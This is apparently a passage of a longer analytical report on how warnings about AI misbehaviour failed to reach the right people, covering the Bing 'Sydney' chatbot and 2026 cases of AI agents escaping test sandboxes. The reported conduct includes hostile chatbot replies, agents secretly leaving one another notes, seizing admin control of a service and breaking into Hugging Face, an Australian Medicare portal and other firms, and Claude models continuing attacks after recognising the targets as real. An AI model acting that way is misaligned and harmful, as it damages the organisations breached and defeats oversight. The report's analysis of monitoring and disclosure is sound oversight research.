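| Summer 2022 | OpenAI shares its next-generation model with Microsoft | Both companies | Microsoft's own account |
| 2022 | Microsoft tests a new version of Bing in India, reportedly with an early GPT-4 and without the joint board's approval | Microsoft, and later the joint board | A former OpenAI employee who had heard about it; a magazine investigation; Microsoft's denial and reported confirmation |
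| 23 November 2022 | A user in India posts hostile replies from Sydney | Microsoft's forum staff | Archived copy of the post |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI warns Microsoft not to rush | Both companies | Unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal |

### The complaints on Microsoft's forum

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, was older than GPT-4. Bing users in India and China came across it in the first half of 2021, according to a Verge report copied in techyes' *Microsoft bing sydney chatbot history ai*. Microsoft began trying chatbots in Bing in 2017, and the first ones used techniques much less powerful than OpenAI's later models.

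On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user, Deepa Gupta, complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had turned rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, its reply, as Gupta posted it, included "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not independently confirm that the replies were genuine, but noted that they resembled the ones users saw in February 2023.

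Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that the customer service representative who answered on the forum did not understand the post and asked whether it was about Bing. The complaint had reached Microsoft, but the employee who received it apparently did not know that the company was testing a chatbot. This is structural secrecy on a very small scale, and there is no reason to think the representative was hiding anything.

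The complaint does not seem to have gone any further. On 19 February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year and that users had given "literally zero negative feedback" of this kind. According to Matsakis, he later conceded that the team seemed to have overlooked some complaints. Microsoft was evidently studying feedback from the tests but had missed what users wrote on its public forum.

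Microsoft receives a great many complaints, and this one stands out mainly because of what happened later. Matsakis forgives Parakhin and his colleagues for not reading a few forum posts, but she is less forgiving about their surprise, because chatbots were already known to go wrong when users provoked them. Microsoft itself had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016, less than 24 hours after its release, when it began posting racist and sexist messages.

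Outsiders found the post only after the launch. Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data-mapping company Nomic, drew attention to it on 20 February 2023, and Willison (2023) linked to it the same day. Microsoft's forum page has since disappeared, and Willison added a note in July 2025 saying that only an archived copy remained.

Microsoft then told reporters that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models" that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Futurism received this statement only after publishing *Beta Busted*, its story on the forum post. The statement says when the tests began but doesn't identify the model running in November 2022, when Gupta complained.

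### The test in India

If Sydney was already using an early GPT-4 when Gupta complained, Microsoft had evidence of how OpenAI's unreleased model treated ordinary users. This fits the dates, since Microsoft has said that OpenAI shared its next-generation model in the summer of 2022. If Gupta was instead talking to one of Microsoft's own older models, the complaint was little evidence about OpenAI's model, and the two companies did not each have part of the same warning.

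The claim that Microsoft was testing GPT-4 came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until he resigned in April 2024. The New York Times published his account in June 2024, and the NZ Herald reprinted it. He said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the joint board's approval. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop the wider release.

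Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and he was campaigning against OpenAI's approach to safety at the time. But he had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, risking the loss of shares worth about $1.7 million. This makes it more likely that he believed what he said, though his sources could still have been wrong.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied the main point, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. The reference to a predecessor is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 2023 policy paper, which dated the board's processes to 2021, unless the process existed before the board took its later form.

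In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that supported Kokotajlo's account. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary by an Indian news outlet, says that Microsoft bypassed the joint board, that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and that Microsoft, after its denial, confirmed it had tested GPT-4 in India. If so, Shaw's statement was wrong on a fact that Microsoft could have checked. That would not prove he lied, since a spokesman depends on what engineers tell him, and Parakhin had also been wrong about the complaints.

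The two accounts of the Indian test differ on when OpenAI knew about it. If OpenAI advised against the test, someone there knew about it before it began, but in Kokotajlo's account the joint board learned of it from reports of Bing's behaviour. Both could be true if the people who gave the advice did not tell the board. People retelling the events may also have confused the advice about India with the later warning about Bing's launch.

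News of the test also did not reach OpenAI's board of directors, which was separate from the joint safety board. According to the New Yorker's account, reproduced in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*, one director, Tasha McCauley, found out when an employee asked her as she left a meeting whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at the company, told the magazine that the episode "just was kind of completely ignored".

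Hilton's remark suggests that people at OpenAI knew about the test, which makes it harder to attribute the directors' ignorance to distance between the two companies. Whether Altman concealed the test depends on whether he knew about it and understood that the directors should be told. The quoted passage does not settle either point.

### OpenAI's warning

OpenAI's warning about the launch itself came in early 2023. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, summarising the Wall Street Journal's report, says OpenAI advised Microsoft not to rush GPT-4 into Bing without further training. Neowin adds that OpenAI thought odd replies were likely because the model was still in development, and that the Journal relied on unnamed sources. No public document shows who gave the warning, who received it or how strongly OpenAI put it.

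If the warning came before the launch on 7 February, Microsoft had at most about five weeks to act on it. That was probably too little time to retrain and retest a model, but enough to postpone the launch or limit the length of conversations. Microsoft did limit conversations within days of the complaints becoming public.

The Journal also reported that some Microsoft employees had been surprised by how soon OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Each company was therefore failing to pass information to the other, though the surprise over ChatGPT was about its release date, while the warning about Bing was about safety.

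Microsoft could say in its defence that it had tested the chatbot extensively. According to its 2023 policy paper, Microsoft and OpenAI tried to provoke harmful behaviour from the model, and a separate team then did the same with the finished chatbot. Other testers looked for problems that might come up in ordinary use. The paper does not report the results. Either the tests did not produce the hostile replies, or Microsoft did not think the replies were serious enough to delay the launch.

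### The launch and the repair

Microsoft presented the new Bing to nearly 100 journalists and analysts at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington (Oreskovic, 2023, *4 key takeaways after using Microsoft's OpenAI-powered search*). It opened the chatbot to a limited number of users at first. By 15 February, a Reddit forum was full of examples of the chatbot scolding users or denying obvious facts, according to The Star's *Users say Microsoft's Bing chatbot gets defensive and testy* (2023).

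The next day the New York Times published a conversation between the chatbot and its technology columnist, Kevin Roose. The replies included a declaration of love, a claim that he was unhappily married, and a stated wish to escape the search engine. A journalist at Tom's Hardware obtained replies about harming enemies and suing newspapers. These replies show what text the system would produce, but they do not show that it had such intentions.

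Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That is a reasonable argument for testing with real users, and Fortune (2023) reported that both companies cited user feedback as one reason for releasing the technology. But Microsoft had already tested Sydney with real users, and at least two had complained.

Microsoft blamed long conversations. Jordi Ribas, who led its search and AI work, wrote that they could confuse the underlying model and lead to answers "in a tone that we did not intend". TweakTown's *Microsoft tells us why its Bing chatbot went off the rails* quotes the company as saying that most people would not encounter the problem, because triggering it took a lot of prompting. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI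 in India*, and later relaxed the limit. Bing also began declining questions about its feelings or about Sydney.

These changes did not require OpenAI to retrain anything. Microsoft controlled the limit on conversation length and the chatbot's instructions, so if it had noticed the November complaint, it could have made the same changes then.

### How well the case fits

The forum complaint is the best evidence of structural secrecy here. A user had recognised the problem before the launch, but the message went no further than a representative who could not interpret it. Knowledge was also split between the companies. OpenAI reportedly doubted that the model was ready, and Microsoft had an example of what might go wrong. Together these would have made a much stronger case for delay than either did alone.

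OpenAI's warning, by contrast, did reach Microsoft, which released the chatbot anyway. If Kokotajlo was right, the joint board, created to bring the two companies' knowledge together, had also learned of the strange behaviour in India before the wider release, so it had all or a good part of the essential facts and failed to act. Getting information to the right place was also not enough at the FDA, which had learned by the end of 2013 that duodenoscopes were spreading infections but took more than a year to warn hospitals.

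If Microsoft used the model in India without the board's approval, it bypassed a review meant to let the board see a model before users did, as well as failing to pass on information. The test would count as concealment if the people who ran it knew approval was required and chose not to tell the board, but they may not have considered a limited trial a release.

The harm was much smaller than in the earlier cases. Roose wrote that the conversation had left him "deeply unsettled", but the reports describe no injuries. thezvi thinks the episode had permanent effects because it put the idea of Sydney into the text that companies use to train later models. That is plausible, since developers train models on internet text, but the effect is much harder to measure than an overdose.

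The fault also became public much faster. An infected patient could not see the bacteria on a scope, but Bing's users could see the chatbot's whole reply and publish it within minutes. This gives some protection against secrecy, but only for faults that users can recognise, and only if somebody pays attention. Gupta's post had been public for almost three months before it attracted notice.

### What the companies have changed

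In 2024 OpenAI announced a new safety and security committee and said its standard paperwork would no longer forbid former employees to criticise it. Kokotajlo and other former employees had argued that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring them. A bypassed review is more likely to become public if former staff can speak freely, though the one Kokotajlo described became public well over a year after Bing's launch.

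In September 2026 OpenAI also introduced a formal process for investigating and publicly reporting model behaviour that it considers unexpected or concerning, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026). Deployers can read these reports, but OpenAI decides what counts as concerning and can only investigate what it knows about. A complaint like Gupta's would still have to get from Microsoft's forum to OpenAI before OpenAI could investigate it.

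Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI the same month. Hindustan Times' *‘Never resist correction, shutdown'* (2026) reports that the code forbids Microsoft's systems from resisting correction or shutdown and treats any breach as a failure. This rule covers how models should behave and does not specify what Microsoft and OpenAI must tell each other before a release.

It is unclear whether the joint safety board still reviews models. Testimony in 2026 gave another reason to question how binding such reviews were. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on a deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Murati testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board's review, and that he had not been telling the truth. The article calls the board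 internal, so it may not have been the one shared with Microsoft.

The two companies still work closely together, and Microsoft now sells OpenAI's most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, to its cloud customers (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*). If one of those customers builds the model into a product, a user's complaint may have to pass through the customer and Microsoft before it reaches OpenAI.

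## AI agent intrusions in 2026: who learned what, and when

Deepa Gupta could see that Bing's chatbot had gone wrong, but several of the organisations whose systems AI agents broke into in 2026 noticed nothing until the developer wrote to them. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take many steps, such as running commands or using websites, without a person directing each one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all acknowledged such intrusions. In each case somebody was training or testing the model and had not meant it to enter anyone else's systems.

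| Whose agents, and where | Event (2026) | Developer knew | Affected organisation knew | Government told | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Noticed the attack itself; learned whose agents they were on 20 July | Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement by 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except one that Anthropic could not reach | Not mentioned by Anthropic | 30 July |
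| OpenAI: a website, in a test by the contractor Irregular | Reportedly May | 29 July | Unclear | Unclear | 4 August |
| Meta: an online service, in a test by Irregular | Reportedly May | Late July | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August |
| Google: three companies, in a test by Irregular | May | July | Before 18 September | Unclear | 18 September |
| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Email sent 10 September, read 11 September | Same email; prime minister's office on 19 September | 24 September |

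### What OpenAI's staff had seen before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and the other was a research model it never planned to release. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and kept the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and went to Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, for material that would help them finish the test.

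OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since May, according to the technical report the company published on 26 August. That month, agents in training runs began using a shared service on OpenAI's research network to leave one another notes, which nobody had intended. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access. It is unclear whom the team told.

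On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. The responders traced it to a hacking test and found that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

By the night of 4 July the agents were using the service so heavily that it stopped working. Responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and told JFrog, the company that makes the software. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

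OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. Responders had identified it on 27 June, but the information apparently went no higher than the people who handle alerts, much as Marshall's constraint on shuttle launches never reached Houston. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. But nobody seems to have drawn the alarming conclusion in June, so this was a weaker warning than the one Thiokol's engineers gave the night before Challenger flew.

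Most of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the episode, and they published 91 pages on the same day as OpenAI's report. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. The May sightings, the June alert and the outage all came earlier.

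### How the two companies found they had the same incident

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack but could not tell who was behind it. On 16 July it published a notice blaming "an autonomous AI agent" and said that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July. Neither company knew at the time that OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack.

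Hugging Face's investigators had come across the network address of OpenAI's shared service, though it is unclear whether they recognised it as OpenAI's. OpenAI had the rest of the evidence on its own machines but was not looking for it.

OpenAI began investigating after a separate alert on 19 July about agents roaming its internal network. The next day its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because an attacker had stolen them. After comparing lists, the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July and said it would publish a fuller account later (OpenAI (2026)).

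Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report about the gap. Ten days is about right counting from 11 July, but the headline suggests that OpenAI knew and kept quiet. By OpenAI's account, it told Hugging Face the day it made the connection, after failing to notice for nine days. That is an unflattering example of structural secrecy, since the information was in OpenAI's own systems.

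### Anthropic's unread transcripts

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July in which its Claude models could have accessed the internet. It found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all its hacking tests. By the following day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything.

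The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of information hidden on another machine. Anthropic had told the models that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left internet access on. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about it until the review.

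The transcripts, which include the reasoning a model writes out as it works, contained signs in plain English that something was wrong. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 made four separate attempts, and in each its reasoning eventually identified the target as a real system, but it carried on. In another, Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its next step would be an attack if the internet were real, then reasoned its way back to the view that it was in a simulation. An unreleased model concluded that its target was real and stopped. BP needed an engineer to interpret the foam report it received, but anyone could have understood these transcripts. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have read the relevant ones for up to three months.

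Anthropic accepts much of this criticism. It says checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner. It also says that it and Irregular could both have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

A fourth party, the operators of a public software registry, had part of the evidence. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model uploaded a malicious package to the registry, whose automatic checks removed it after about an hour. By then, fifteen real systems had run it. The operators evidently could not tell that the package came from an AI company's test, and Anthropic informed them after its review.

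### One contractor and four developers

Irregular is an evaluation contractor, an outside firm that builds or runs tests of a developer's models. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes it as a startup with offices in Israel and the United States, trusted by leading AI companies to evaluate their most advanced systems. Several competitors used Irregular, so one mistake in its test environment affected all of them.

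Irregular, the shared contractor, also seems to have warned its other clients within days of hearing from one, which AECL never did for the hospitals with a Therac-25. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and OpenAI says Irregular notified it on 29 July. Irregular told Google at about the same time, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*, and also told Meta, according to Hamit's (2026) *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*.

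The public found out more slowly. OpenAI disclosed its case on 4 August. Meta confirmed a case of its own the next day, blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular and promising a full retrospective. Google said nothing publicly until 18 September, when it confirmed that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* says the confirmation followed a Wall Street Journal report and Google had detected the incidents in July.

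Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the piecemeal announcements made one supplier's badly configured test look like four companies losing control of their models, and therefore like evidence about what AI can do. Irregular had linked the Meta case to Anthropic's as early as August, so the link still missing was Google's. Constantin is right about how the models got online, but they behaved differently once there. Opus 4.7 kept going after its reasoning had identified the target as real, which a contractor's mistake does not explain.

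Google explained its silence by saying that Gemini's safety mechanisms had stopped the model, so the behaviour was not misalignment (an AI system acting in ways its makers did not intend) and did not require public disclosure. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president of security engineering, as saying the company had made sure the three businesses knew.

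Google's silence resembles Olympus's decision not to warn its American customers. In both cases the company whose product had failed decided whether the failure was worth mentioning. Google's silence did less harm, because Google had told the affected companies and Irregular had told the other developers. By the definition used here, it was not concealment from anyone who had been attacked. But other developers and testers could have benefited from knowing that the problem was wider than anyone had admitted.

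Irregular is probably the only company that could count all the cases in its tests. According to The Record, Irregular gave no total when it published its findings in August and wrote of "several" and "a handful" of incidents.

A test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also evaluates OpenAI's models, went differently because the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the tests and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detection, though the time since the activity began may have been longer. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) also lists a model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, so that summer's disclosures were not limited to American companies.

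### The email about Medicare

The Australian case began on 19 June (18 June in the United States). In an internal test, OpenAI had set an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

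Most of the later dates come from nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranged into a timeline. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during the review that followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI waited another 29 days before telling anyone in Australia.

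On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody there saw the message for almost 36 hours, until a daily check of the inbox on the afternoon of Friday 11 September. The agency confirmed the weakness the following Tuesday, rated its impact "low" and took the portal offline. The minister responsible for the agency heard later that week. The offices of the prime minister and deputy prime minister, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September.

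OpenAI's choice of address partly explains the nine-day delay. Its email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for outside bug reports, so the agency handled it as a bug. But the email also said that an OpenAI model had got in, and it offered a briefing, so Australia was responsible for some of the delay. On 19 September a ministerial staff member asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, and suggested doing so because "we will get asked when they were advised."

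The documents also show officials trying to control when the public found out. The day before, the agency's chief information security officer had written that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. This is weak evidence of an intention to hide the breach, since he may have wanted time to secure the system and the government announced the breach within a week.

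Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By then OpenAI's security team had known of the breach for weeks. The published accounts do not establish whether Altman also knew and concealed it, or whether the security team's news had not reached him before he met the government concerned.

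### What the companies told the Australian inquiry

On 28 September OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the breaches and for its response to them. Eight days later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology in Sydney to a parliamentary committee on AI. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and had since learned to tell people even when its information was partial.

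He gave a second reason when committee members asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. People at the company had thought of the incident as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact "the technical counterparties", as quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is a good description of structural secrecy, since engineers wrote to other engineers, who were slow to see that the prime minister would want to know.

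Both explanations are believable. Checking facts could explain a few days' silence, perhaps two weeks, but it is a poor excuse for 29 days, because Services Australia could have used that time to check its own logs and close the hole in its portal. People at OpenAI knew about the breach and chose to wait, which brings the delay close to concealment. But OpenAI volunteered the information when it might easily have got away with saying nothing. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had already promised to find out why government systems missed it (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

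OpenAI says it now notifies people immediately. It told the state government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, shortly before the hearing. Kwon credited real-time monitoring of models in training, which sets off an alarm when they use the internet in ways they should not.

In November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid government review, including a duty to report AI incidents by a deadline. The federal police had told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

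### Records that nobody was reading

The developers' explanations are similar. The models were being tested without the safeguards that customers get, which OpenAI and Anthropic both say would have caught or blocked the behaviour. Where Irregular was involved, the models had been told that nothing they touched was real. The developers also say that nobody had seen agents behave quite like this before.

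The developers had records of nearly all the intrusions. Anthropic's transcripts covered the events of April, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs. In September, Services Australia searched its own logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted, so the agency may well have had evidence of the June breach all along.

The companies' best defence is the volume of data involved. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and test runs, far more than any team of people could read. The company is now using its own models to go through about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic told the committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for intrusions into Australian government websites and found none. Searches on this scale are also much easier with an example to work from, and the companies had none before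 July.

This defence covers the Medicare breach better than the others. Anthropic found its three incidents in two days, and testers who ask a model to hack without its usual safeguards have an obvious reason to check whether it can reach the internet. Volume does not explain the Hugging Face case at all, because a monitoring tool had picked the important sign of 27 June out of billions of runs and people had investigated it. Better monitoring would have produced another alert for the same staff, who had already decided that the test could continue. Mark Hafle was in a similar position at Macondo.

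### How the cases came to light

Everything in the table is public because somebody chose to disclose it or talked to a reporter, and most of it goes back to Hugging Face's notice of 16 July. The notice helped OpenAI recognise its own agents' work. OpenAI's announcement five days later prompted Anthropic's review. That review alerted Irregular, which then told the others. OpenAI also began searching its older runs after the Hugging Face incident, and found the Medicare breach. Even without the notice, OpenAI would probably have contacted Hugging Face, because its own alert led it to the stolen credentials, but Hugging Face could then have kept the matter private.

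Hugging Face was unusual among the victims because it noticed the attack. It is a technology company with its own security staff, and the attack was large. The intrusions that only the developer noticed were smaller, and their victims could not have reported them. In such cases the developer may hold the only record that anyone connects with an AI model, and the victim may have no record it would think to check, which reverses the position with the Therac-25.

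These cases therefore do not show how often such intrusions happen. They come from companies that searched their records and disclosed what they found, and the searches have limits. OpenAI is going back only to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, but the public knows the names of only a few. EDRM advises companies to ask whether they could reconstruct an agent's actions from their logs, and whether those logs would still exist when needed. An organisation that deletes its logs after a few months may hear from a developer too late to check the developer's account.

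## Models sold through cloud platforms: who keeps and reads the usage records

The developers found most of the intrusions of 2026 in records of their own tests, which they could search freely. When a customer uses a model, the records may belong to a different company or cover only part of the traffic, and sometimes nobody keeps any. This depends largely on how the customer got the model.

A customer can buy access to a model from its developer or from a cloud provider, which hosts models, often made by other companies, and sells access to them. A customer can also use a product that another company has built on the model, as Bing's users did, or download the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on machines it controls.

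### Buying from the developer

By default, OpenAI logs what business customers send to its models and what the models return, and keeps the logs for up to 30 days to enforce its usage policies. It can keep them longer if the law requires it, or to protect its services or other people from harm.

For customers with a zero data retention agreement, OpenAI's software scans each request as it passes through, but the company keeps no prompts (what the customer sends) or outputs, apart from images that may show child sexual abuse. These customers are responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules. OpenAI can withdraw the arrangement from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice, where it needs to "investigate or prevent severe risk activity".

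Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards for general sale. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic requires prompts and outputs from such models to be kept for 30 days "on every platform where these models are offered", even for customers who had zero retention with its earlier models. Software checks the stored data. Anthropic's staff can read a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after the software has flagged it, and the company logs each time they do. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* relayed a report that Anthropic keeps flagged content for up to two years.

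Anthropic's reason was that scanning requests one at a time misses some attacks. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, and each looks like an isolated failure. Stolen passwords are also hard to spot without a record of how the account is normally used. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged the same limit and gave an example that involves no attacker, in which an agent keeps acting after its user has told it to stop.

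### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells other companies' models through a service called Bedrock and runs them in accounts that the developers cannot enter. For models that permit it, such as Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps no prompts or outputs. For OpenAI's models, except a few whose weights anyone can download, it keeps for up to 30 days the traffic that its software flags. It keeps all Claude Fable traffic for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review flagged Fable traffic. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the stored data "are not shared with third-party model providers".

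InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported a different arrangement in June. AWS had agreed that customers who wanted Fable must let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people read them. AWS's *Data retention* now describes the setting for this sharing as a legacy one that no longer causes any data to be shared. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* also allowed AWS to give developers "classifier metrics" (figures from its scanning software). The current version has no such clause, though AWS and a developer could still exchange figures under a private contract.

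Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for models it classes as "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra and Sol, and keeps them for up to 30 days. It leaves logging off by default for most other models that it hosts for outside companies. Google and the models' developers both scan the Advanced AI logs with software, and Google's employees may look at what the software flags.

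Google and Anthropic give different accounts of where Fable data goes. Google says that customers "must enable sharing this data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring", while Anthropic says the data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be right if Anthropic's software examines the logs there and sends nothing out. Or Google may not have updated a passage written in June, when AWS had the same requirement. A customer reading both accounts would not know whether anyone at Anthropic can see its prompts.

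Under one of its two arrangements, Microsoft hosts and sells OpenAI's models itself and tells customers that their prompts and outputs "are NOT available to OpenAI". If its software finds signs of abuse, Microsoft may store a sample for its own reviewers. Approved customers can switch off the storage and the human review, although Microsoft has warned that detection "may be less accurate" without reviewers.

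Anthropic runs the Claude service even when customers buy it from Microsoft. In *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, its guide to using Claude on Microsoft's platform, Anthropic says that it reviews flagged content itself and stores classifier scores, identifiers and billing data on its own systems. Fable runs only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Each response carries identifiers that help support staff find the same request in both companies' systems. A customer reporting a fault can pass these on so that both companies can look at the same event. BP and Halliburton had no such way to look at their cement tests together.

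| How the customer gets the model | Who keeps prompts and outputs | Who checks them | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI directly, by default | OpenAI, up to 30 days | OpenAI | Everything |
| OpenAI directly, zero retention | Nobody at OpenAI | OpenAI's software, one request at a time | Safety signals |
| Claude Fable from Anthropic | Anthropic, normally 30 days | Anthropic | Everything |
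| OpenAI's latest models on Bedrock | AWS, flagged traffic only, up to 30 days | AWS's software | No prompts or outputs |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | AWS, up to 30 days | AWS | No prompts or outputs |
| Claude Fable on Google Cloud | Google, up to 30 days | Google's and Anthropic's software; Google's staff | Google and Anthropic differ |
| OpenAI's models from Microsoft | Microsoft, a sample of suspicious traffic | Microsoft | No prompts or outputs |
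| Claude Fable from Microsoft | Anthropic, normally 30 days | Anthropic | Everything |
| Downloaded weights | The customer, if it chooses to | The customer | Nothing |

These are the standard terms, but large customers can often negotiate others. AWS, for example, is giving eligible businesses zero retention on Fable until the end of 2026.

### Products and downloaded models

A product built on a model adds another company between the user and the company hosting the model. The product's maker usually has the user's account, conversation history and complaints. The host receives requests from the product's maker and may not be able to tell one user from another. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some products built on Claude can offer zero retention with Fable to their own eligible business customers. A person who notices a fault in such a product may therefore be dealing with a company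 that has little to show Anthropic, and Anthropic will have no log. Even where logs exist, someone has to pass the complaint on, and Microsoft's forum staff did not pass on Deepa Gupta's.

When a customer downloads a model's weights, only the customer has a record of how the model is used. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* states, "You're responsible for how data is processed when you use the model." A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in such a model may not know who is running it.

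When Microsoft hosts another company's model as a paid service, it does not share customers' prompts with the developer, but it may share their contact details and how much they use the model. The developer could use that information to warn customers about a known fault, but not to detect new faults.

### Scattered responsibility and central records

In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argued that several companies, linked by flows of data, increasingly produce and run AI systems together. Because a system's behaviour results from what all of them do, it is hard to hold any one of them to account. Each company can also see only part of the chain, a limit the researchers called the "accountability horizon".

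Cloud contracts can limit in writing what a model's developer sees. OpenAI cannot read the prompts that Microsoft's customers send to its models, because Microsoft promises those customers that it won't share them. This is structural secrecy rather than concealment, since OpenAI has no right to the prompts. Unlike with the memos that never reached Thiokol, the customers want this separation.

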